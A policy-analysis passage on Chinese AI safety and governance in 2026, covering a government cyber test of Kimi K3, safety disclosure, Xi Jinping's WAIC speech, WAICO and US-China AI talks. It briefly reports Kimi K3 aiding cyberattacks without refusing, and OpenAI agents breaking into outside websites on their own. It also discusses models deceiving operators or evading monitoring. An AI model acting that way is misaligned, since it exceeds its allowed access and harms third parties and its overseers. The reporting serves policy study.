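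In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far a model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need some 20 hours for it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figures:

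| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, average score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Browser flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Network attack, average steps completed | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could break into small and poorly defended company networks by itself if it was given a way in and told to attack. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result may not apply to a well-guarded company. The result still fits Remler's forecast that Chinese models might begin to carry out complex attacks without human help in 2026.

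Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop and carry out attacks, which it did without refusing. The testers switched off the American models' usual user-facing safeguards to measure their full capability. The test therefore compares ability fairly but not safety, because it shows what Kimi K3's safeguards failed to block but not what the American ones would have blocked. As Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the American models were also unnamed, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the comparison.

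CAISI's broader claims about China warrant more caution. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and said the gap was widening. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a fairly steady gap. The British institute has reported that the gap for open models narrowed from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven.

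These estimates cover different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and DeepSeek has a product to sell. The Kimi K3 result deserves more confidence because a second government took part and the institutes described the tasks in detail. The American models were also much better at attacking computers, which is not a finding that someone looking only for alarming news about China would have chosen.

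### Whether safety kept pace with capability

Because the AI-45° Law has no units, it gives a clear answer only where capability has risen and safety has not.

According to Concordia AI's first report, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. The drop in refusals at Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax was worse, because their models became less safe while the developers were improving their reasoning. At least for harmful biology questions, the safety of these Chinese models lagged well behind their capability for a time. The later recovery in refusals narrowed the gap, but by how much depends on how one measures capability.

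The gap was still plain for cyberattacks in July 2026. Kimi K3 was more capable than earlier open-weight models and had new offensive abilities, but it had no working safeguards against their misuse. In late October, *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. The change came three months after the British and American test, but the timing alone does not prove that the test caused it.

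Some American developers did better on misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' risk low in 2025 even though those models were among the most capable, so their safeguards must have been improving or strong from the start. xAI, the developer of Grok, did not keep the risk of loss of control low. American models also need better safeguards than Chinese ones to be equally safe, because a safeguard that fails one time in a thousand matters more in a model that can take over a browser than in one that cannot.

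Neither China nor the United States has a strong record on loss of control. Concordia AI found no progress in early 2026, and most models in its first report fell short on honesty. The week the Kimi K3 results came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models had tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The most serious incident in these sources involved American models, perhaps because the most capable models are the most able to cause one.

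The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. In "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, no company scored higher than C-minus and most got a D or worse. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said they would now take account of what competitors were doing. Sceptics who treat a broken promise as proof that a Chinese company was never sincere about safety would have to conclude the same about several American companies.

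Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, mostly from published documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The index may therefore underrate companies that do safety work without publishing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk.

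### What Chinese companies publish about testing

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab48. Only nine of the 31 had results available by the day of release. Late results are a particular problem for open-weight models, because people have already downloaded copies by then.

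SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it gave a figure or a substantial finding about a particular model, on matters such as harmful answers, refusals, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A developer's general statement that it had tested its models did not count, and a result for a main model did not count for its other versions. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and published a thorough test of only the largest would score one out of ten. The firm warned that the figures cannot be used to rank companies by safety, and that the lack of a published result does not prove that no test was done. The Reuters story gives no American figure for comparison, so the 3.6 percent figure shows that Chinese developers disclose little, but not how much less they disclose than developers elsewhere.

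Remler found that the documents Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish with their models contain little about security, while American competitors describe their tests against manipulation. No Chinese technical paper he examined mentioned testing for biological risks. A Stanford University transparency index also ranked Alibaba and DeepSeek below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek says that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk, but a hospital or a foreign regulator cannot check these claims without results for a named model.

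CAICT could fill part of the gap. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. Remler also complains that CAICT has published its earlier results briefly and without naming the models, which protects the companies and gives users little information.

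In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the most detailed policy connected with a Chinese developer. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the main objections to open weights and add that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards. They conclude that open-weight developers should set stricter danger thresholds than companies that keep control of their models. Companies that profit from open models rarely set out the case for caution so plainly. Concordia AI, which presents its monitoring as independent, now also writes policy with a company in the industry it monitors.

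The framework adopts red and yellow lines for loss of control from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it leaves loss of control out of its own list of risks. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control worse, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. The omission is consistent, because the list covers only risks that openness increases. It is less convincing given their own warning that nobody can reverse a release, since the developer of a closed model that deceived its operators could at least switch it off. They partly recognise this problem when they warn, under accidents, that a flaw such as the ability to outwit monitoring could spread from one published model to the many products built on it.

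## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, China made its most ambitious diplomatic effort on AI so far. On 16 July, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The next day, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the first time he had done so in person. Two Chinese agencies released their own proposals around the time of the conference. Governments had also met in Geneva earlier that month for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

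Xi had rarely spoken about AI at length in public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina collection of specialists' comments, that he made his fullest earlier remarks in closed Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them. The Shanghai speech is therefore unusually good evidence of what the leadership wants foreigners and its own officials to hear.

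### The speech of 17 July

*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, divides the speech into four points. In the first, on growth, Xi said countries should encourage open-source AI and use the technology to modernise old industries and build new ones. The second, on risk, contains nearly everything he said on safety. In the third, he asked that AI reflect "humanity's common values" and help civilisations to understand one another. In the fourth, on institutions, he called for an important role for the United Nations, closer coordination of national AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and help for poorer countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

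Xi called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The demand for human control repeats the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word. The four measures are more specific, and they reappeared two months later in the third edition of TC260's framework as the means of preventing loss of control. China itself has only partly built such a system. The framework is only advisory, and China's 2025 emergency guideline for AI companies does not cover an AI system that escapes its operators.

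In the same point, Xi said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but the United States defends its chip export controls on national security grounds. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, adds that both the United States and the European Union have restricted technology imports from China on the same grounds. She also quotes Xi as saying that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance.

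Xi did not explain how to tell an overstretched security claim from a sound one. A government that blocks Chinese toys because they contain a chip is probably overstretching, but one that refuses to let a hospital run a model with no safeguards against hacking may not be. China is in a weak position to object to broad definitions of security, because *anquan* covers everything from software faults to criticism of the party, and TC260 counts foreign export controls as an AI safety risk.

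Xi ended with three offers to developing countries for the next five years:

- **Training.** China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.
- **Regional centres.** China will develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with the regional organisations of Southeast Asia, the Arab countries, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean, as well as with BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a Eurasian security bloc).
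- **Weather warnings.** China will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a meteorological warning system that runs on AI.

The 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year. If only WAICO's other 37 founding members shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year, but the offer is open to developing countries in general. That could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, though much depends on whether a "place" means a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory. MAZU might save lives by warning a town about a flood, but it uses AI for public safety and does not make AI itself safer.

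### "Inherent and secondary risks"

Xi told his audience to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Both terms match categories in TC260's framework, where inherent risks lie in the technology itself and secondary risks are its wider effects on society. Xi addressed the framework's remaining category, risks from how people use AI, separately when he spoke of abuse and malicious use.

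Arcesati takes the word "inherent" as a clue that Xi may be concerned about flaws in how models are designed. She finds it more striking that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" (失控). He had used the term in January about future technologies in general but, as far as she knows, never before about AI in particular. The foreign ministry's English summary does not contain the phrase and, on this point, includes only the familiar demand for human control.

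She doubts this means that Chinese leaders agree with foreign specialists who worry about alignment. The word "controllable" (可控) has long been common in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theory journal seemed to her to widen the meaning further, to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A chatbot that made people intellectually lazy would threaten control in that sense even if it followed every instruction.

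Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". In earlier speeches, Chinese leaders tended to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly among other subjects. This time Xi gave the risks a prominent place, and he had dwelt on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before. Lu argues that Chinese decision-makers thought regulating applications was enough while Chinese models were well behind the best. As the models approach the frontier, she says, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead and to have foreigners adopt its products.

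Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Xi could have given the same speech because he feared loss of control over AI or because he wanted to reassure foreign customers. Domestic rules would be better evidence of his motive, since a leader who feared loss of control would impose binding tests on developers even if no foreigner noticed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. By September China was drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which fits her forecast, but it still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models, as Lu had observed.

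In the speech, Xi used the Chinese word *neisheng* ("inherent") as TC260 does, to describe built-in dangers. The speech is therefore not evidence that he has adopted the laboratory's concept of inherently safe AI, which uses the same word. TC260 was already writing about inherent risks in September 2024, before the laboratory began promoting its concept.

### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, which he attended on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up preparations for the organisation.

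No other government had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Kazakhstan opened a draft of the agreement to public comment until 15 July, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Its deputy prime minister signed the agreement the next day, which left little time to consider any comments.

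Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Together with the original list, which the Russian news outlet 360 published, that makes 37 named signatories:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
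| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

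By November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, one more than these lists contain.

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join, and ratifying or accepting it makes it binding on that government. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify China, which, as the treaty's depositary, keeps the official text and records who has joined.

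The agreement's effective date is unclear. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November 2026 as the effective date of the agreement in one sentence and of the Russian decree in another. The date is probably the decree's, because only China had ratified the agreement by 9 November, and it could have entered into force that month only if it needed very few ratifications.

Xi said in July that WAICO had "come into being", and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also reported its creation. In November, Guo still spoke of preparing the organisation and making it operational. By then WAICO had a treaty and a planned headquarters but had not yet done any work by which it could be judged.

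### Who stayed away

None of the 37 named countries belongs to the European Union or to the G7, the group of large wealthy democracies that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. India is also missing. Thailand's absence is more surprising, because its prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony and, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, joined the other speakers in supporting Xi's proposals. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) says that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference. Most of them did not sign.

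Their reasons largely have to be inferred. Wealthy countries need Chinese training less, and American allies may not want to strengthen an organisation whose host denounces American security policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative open to them, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU itself, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which favours growth.

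The two camps overlap, however. On 25 June Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica by signing its partnership statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Joining both is sensible for a country that builds no frontier models, since both offer technology and neither has so far required it to choose. Signing the WAICO agreement is therefore weak evidence of support for China's views on AI.

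### What the agreement commits members to

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the treaty makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". As an independent body, it is not part of the United Nations, though Klerk says it will treat the UN as the central forum.

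The fullest list of WAICO's tasks comes from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several Central Asian states. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different countries work together, and supporting open-source development. It also lists wider access to AI and the promotion of "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" products among the objectives. Klerk adds joint research and education, the coordination of national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. The Kazakh draft limited cooperation to civilian purposes, which would exclude military AI from WAICO's work.

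None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or keep AI below a danger threshold, and none describes inspections or penalties. They also leave out how WAICO will make decisions, who will pay for it and how many countries must ratify the treaty. The treaty's detailed articles may cover some of these matters. But a binding safety duty would be its most newsworthy provision, and the Chinese government, which wants credit for responsible leadership, would have had good reason to announce one.

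WAICO is therefore very different from the international body that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice in 2024. That body would have set safety standards, and countries that ignored them could have lost access to markets. WAICO's importance for safety will depend mostly on its work on standards. If members agreed, for example, that every AI agent must keep a record of its actions and stop when a person tells it to, a company selling agents in Jakarta, Nairobi and São Paulo would have a strong reason to comply. But members could equally well spend years on standards that have little to do with safety, such as those for file formats.

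The agreement still goes further legally than China's earlier texts. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Action Plan of 2025 had no signatories, so it was unclear which governments accepted them. WAICO's members can later ask one another what they have done.

### Guterres, the members and the sceptics

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the opening of WAIC the next day. Xinhua reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His praise is valuable to an organisation outside the UN system, but it did not make WAICO a UN project or commit any member state. Guterres also said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO includes 38 of the UN's 193 members, so it does not yet meet that standard.

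Members have mostly talked about what they hope to receive. Uzbekistan expects foreign partnerships, expertise and advanced technology, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's AI ministry wanted help with skills and a narrower technological gap. On the Chinese side, Wang Yi similarly told Pakistan's foreign minister that the organisation should build consensus and capacity and prevent an "intelligence divide" between countries, according to 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (2026).

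Schaefer describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to build on Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most, because many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they had no part in writing. But China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and she will remain unconvinced until a broader range of countries signs. The eight countries that signed at the end of July don't meet that condition, because they are from the same regions as the first 29. However, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are large countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing, so WAICO extends beyond China's closest partners.

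Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's description of itself as part of the developing world becomes harder to believe as its economic power grows. She also sees nothing in the documents to show that Beijing would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is training a language model on its own government data, indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing would welcome that project if it meant its appeals for diversity literally, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing doing so.

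Her objection is strongest where members' interests conflict with China's. Beijing has no political reason to give Lesotho a bad flood-warning system, but it does have a political reason to prefer standards under which a model that avoids the subject of Taiwan counts as safe.

### Geneva and the two Chinese initiatives

China has long said that the United Nations should lead on AI, and all 193 member states could take part on equal terms in the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues summarise the American and European statements there, but not a Chinese one. During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, a result that suits Beijing. Most other groups put safety first.

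That ranking helps explain the design of China's programme. If most governments want access above all, courses and centres will attract more of them than safety inspections will. The ranking also weakens the charge that Beijing imposed its agenda on the developing world. It does not show that access is more urgent than safety, because a government's priorities partly reflect what it lacks today.

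The UN's scientific panel on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also presented its first report at the dialogue. According to the report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The first finding supports Xi's warning about control, and the second supports his complaint about a solo performance. However, China is far better placed than countries with almost no such computing power.

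CAICT, the government think tank that evaluates models, launched an initiative on shared testing at another Geneva meeting that week, the AI for Good summit. It called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their ability to evaluate large models. This proposal comes closer to practical safety work than any other Chinese proposal that month, because countries that run the same tests can compare results. Its value depends on whether the shared tests would cover dangers such as deception and self-replication or only accuracy and speed.

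The CAC's initiative on the global governance of AI agents devotes a section to "respecting diverse governance models", which Costigan reads as part of the appeal to countries outside the West. The section continues China's insistence on national sovereignty, which is harder to apply to agents than to most software. If a Malaysian traveller's agent books a hotel through a Brazilian company's agent and pays for the wrong month, the two countries may have different rules on who is liable, what the agents may do with the traveller's data and when a person must approve a payment. Respect for diverse models leaves such rules to each government, but agents that work across borders need at least some rules in common. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard speakers at WAIC discuss questions like these, including whether agents from different countries will be able to work together and whether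 robots should have identity numbers so that authorities can monitor them throughout their service lives.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, released an action plan for AI cooperation at the conference. The plan covers eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and "security governance", and promises scientific public goods for the Global South. The agency also published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries.

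### The balance between safety and access

Most of this programme concerns access to technology. Every figure Xi announced (5,000 places, six regional partners and 30 countries) measures access, and his safety point includes no deadline or named institution. Of the three functions the RCC lists for WAICO, only harmonising standards has an obvious use in safety. Security governance is one of the eight areas in the planning agency's plan.

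This count somewhat understates the safety content, because capacity building can improve safety as well as widen access to expertise. A Zambian official who learns to test a medical chatbot before hospitals buy it gains expertise and makes patients safer. Countries without such officials have to trust what developers tell them, including the makers of many Chinese models, who publish few safety results. If China used a tenth of the 5,000 places to train people to evaluate models, including Chinese ones, 500 more people could check developers' claims.

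There is no sign yet that China plans to use the places in this way. In November, Guo said WAICO would next focus on practical cooperation with the Global South and on capacity building, so that all countries could share in AI's opportunities and benefits. Yicai's account of his remarks includes no mention of AI's risks.

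## Talks with the United States and the question of open models, 2024 to 2026

The United States, the other main developer of frontier AI, stayed out of WAICO, so China's contacts with it on AI depend largely on direct talks. The two governments held one official dialogue on AI in 2024 and resumed talks in 2026. The main American aim in 2026 was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with China's preference for open-weight models.

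### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

The 2024 dialogue took place in Geneva in May. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), reports that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts. China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls on AI chips.

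In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire takes this as evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he knows the subject well but also has a record to defend. Another possible explanation is the foreign ministry's shortage of technical staff, which would have made it hard for China's diplomats to discuss model testing whatever Beijing's motives were.

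Former American officials also disagree about who wanted the talks. McGuire writes that China had long sought them. Julian Gewirtz, who was the National Security Council's senior director for China, remembers Beijing giving the idea a "cold shoulder" at first. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he says Beijing changed its mind after realising that talks had little downside. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing may have used the talks to pursue access to chips once they began, but it did not seek them for that purpose.

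In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. The statement was valuable but required little of either government, since each already thought the restraint was in its own interest.

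The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Gewirtz says senior members of the Trump administration mocked AI safety until Anthropic's Claude Mythos model changed their minds. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. China did not specify the dialogue's subject in its announcement, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months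 to begin.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that first exchange in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. Xinhua reported in China Daily that it took place during trade negotiations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trade officials have the authority that the foreign ministry lacked in Geneva, but they also routinely discuss chips, which makes it harder to keep safety separate from export controls.

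Xi went to Washington later that month. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". The two governments otherwise described the agreement in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But they counted the meetings differently. The US administration called the November talks "inaugural", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the "next" exchange.

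Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

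The choice between the two versions matters because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

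The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. A Caixin article by Gilad Abiri on 24 November still listed it as upcoming. Both reports predate the 27th, so they do not show whether the delegations met or what they achieved. Abiri suggested that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had already said on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

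### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 summits. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. A telephone call could help if the American official who answered knew what had happened.

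Government officials might not know about a serious incident at an AI company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

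China has only part of the reporting system Triolo describes, because its 2025 emergency guideline is not binding and does not cover loss of control. A company whose AI agent had escaped might therefore not tell the Chinese official responsible for warning Washington.

Some on the Chinese side want a more demanding system. The state media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November round settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a "major risk" or a severe loss of control. These definitions would have to come first, because otherwise Washington might use the channel to report escaped AI agents while Beijing expected warnings about political deepfakes, which are also a matter of *anquan* (safety or security).

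### Whether Beijing would keep a safety agreement

McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. He doubts this is enough to produce an agreement, because he thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States. He put China about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. He argues that as long as China believes it can catch up, it will not accept limits that slow it down, and that nobody could verify its compliance if it did. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

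He proposes "maximum pressure", under which the United States would close the gaps in its chip controls, widen its lead to 18 or 24 months, and talk to China only about safety. He argues that if China were far behind, it would have a reason to want limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

Under this plan, China might have more reason than the United States to want an agreement. With a two-year lead, Washington would have little need to accept limits on its own models, and Beijing would have little to offer in return. The pressure might also convince Chinese leaders that safety talks are meant to keep China behind. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, already thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks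 highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

McGuire had written that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. An agreement to keep humans involved in all major military operations would prove him wrong, but the one reported from the Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence because it is unwritten and only Bessent has described it in any detail.

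### The case for a narrow exchange

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, agrees that the Geneva talks failed but thinks conditions have changed. His main evidence is that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for extreme risks, which he takes as a sign that both countries are now concerned about them. He therefore thinks specialists from the two countries could have the technical discussion that was impossible in 2024.

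Scott Singer wants the talks to start with how to test models, including how to organise red teams. He would not let either side reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. That line is hard to draw. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns in the ChinaTalk interview that learning how to test for a capability can help a developer build it. For example, a detailed exam on repairing failed virus experiments would also show a developer what to teach a model.

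Sheehan still thinks the exchange is worthwhile at a fairly general level. He says Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, partly because they spend so much effort complying with other regulations. Better Chinese testing would make Americans safer even if the two countries never tested a model together, because criminals anywhere can misuse a Chinese model.

In their reply to McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander say they think he treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They want technical experts to meet regularly without bargaining. Following an idea of Sheehan's, they want each country to adopt safety measures "in parallel", for its own reasons, as both did with nuclear decisions. Red lines could come later, once there was some trust. McGuire also expects no agreement soon, and he said after the September summit that dialogue could help each government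 understand the risks. They mainly disagree with him about whether the United States should use the years before any agreement to increase its lead and force a deal.

The parallel approach works where safety is in a country's own interest, but not where a precaution reduces a company's market share and benefits mainly foreigners. For example, a Chinese company that delayed a model for six months to protect American banks would bear the cost while others gained. In such cases a bargain may be necessary.

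### Cautious optimism in China

Around the May summit, the newsletter AI Safety in China collected the views of Chinese experts, which it notes are not official policy. The experts mostly wanted something close to Singer's proposal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined AI accidents, and a way to communicate about real ones. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and agreeing on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems. He considered a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

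Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set stricter conditions. Each side should share as much as it receives, and China should not have to submit to American rules for assessing risk. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. This position would let China object to much of American technology policy even in talks that did not cover chips.

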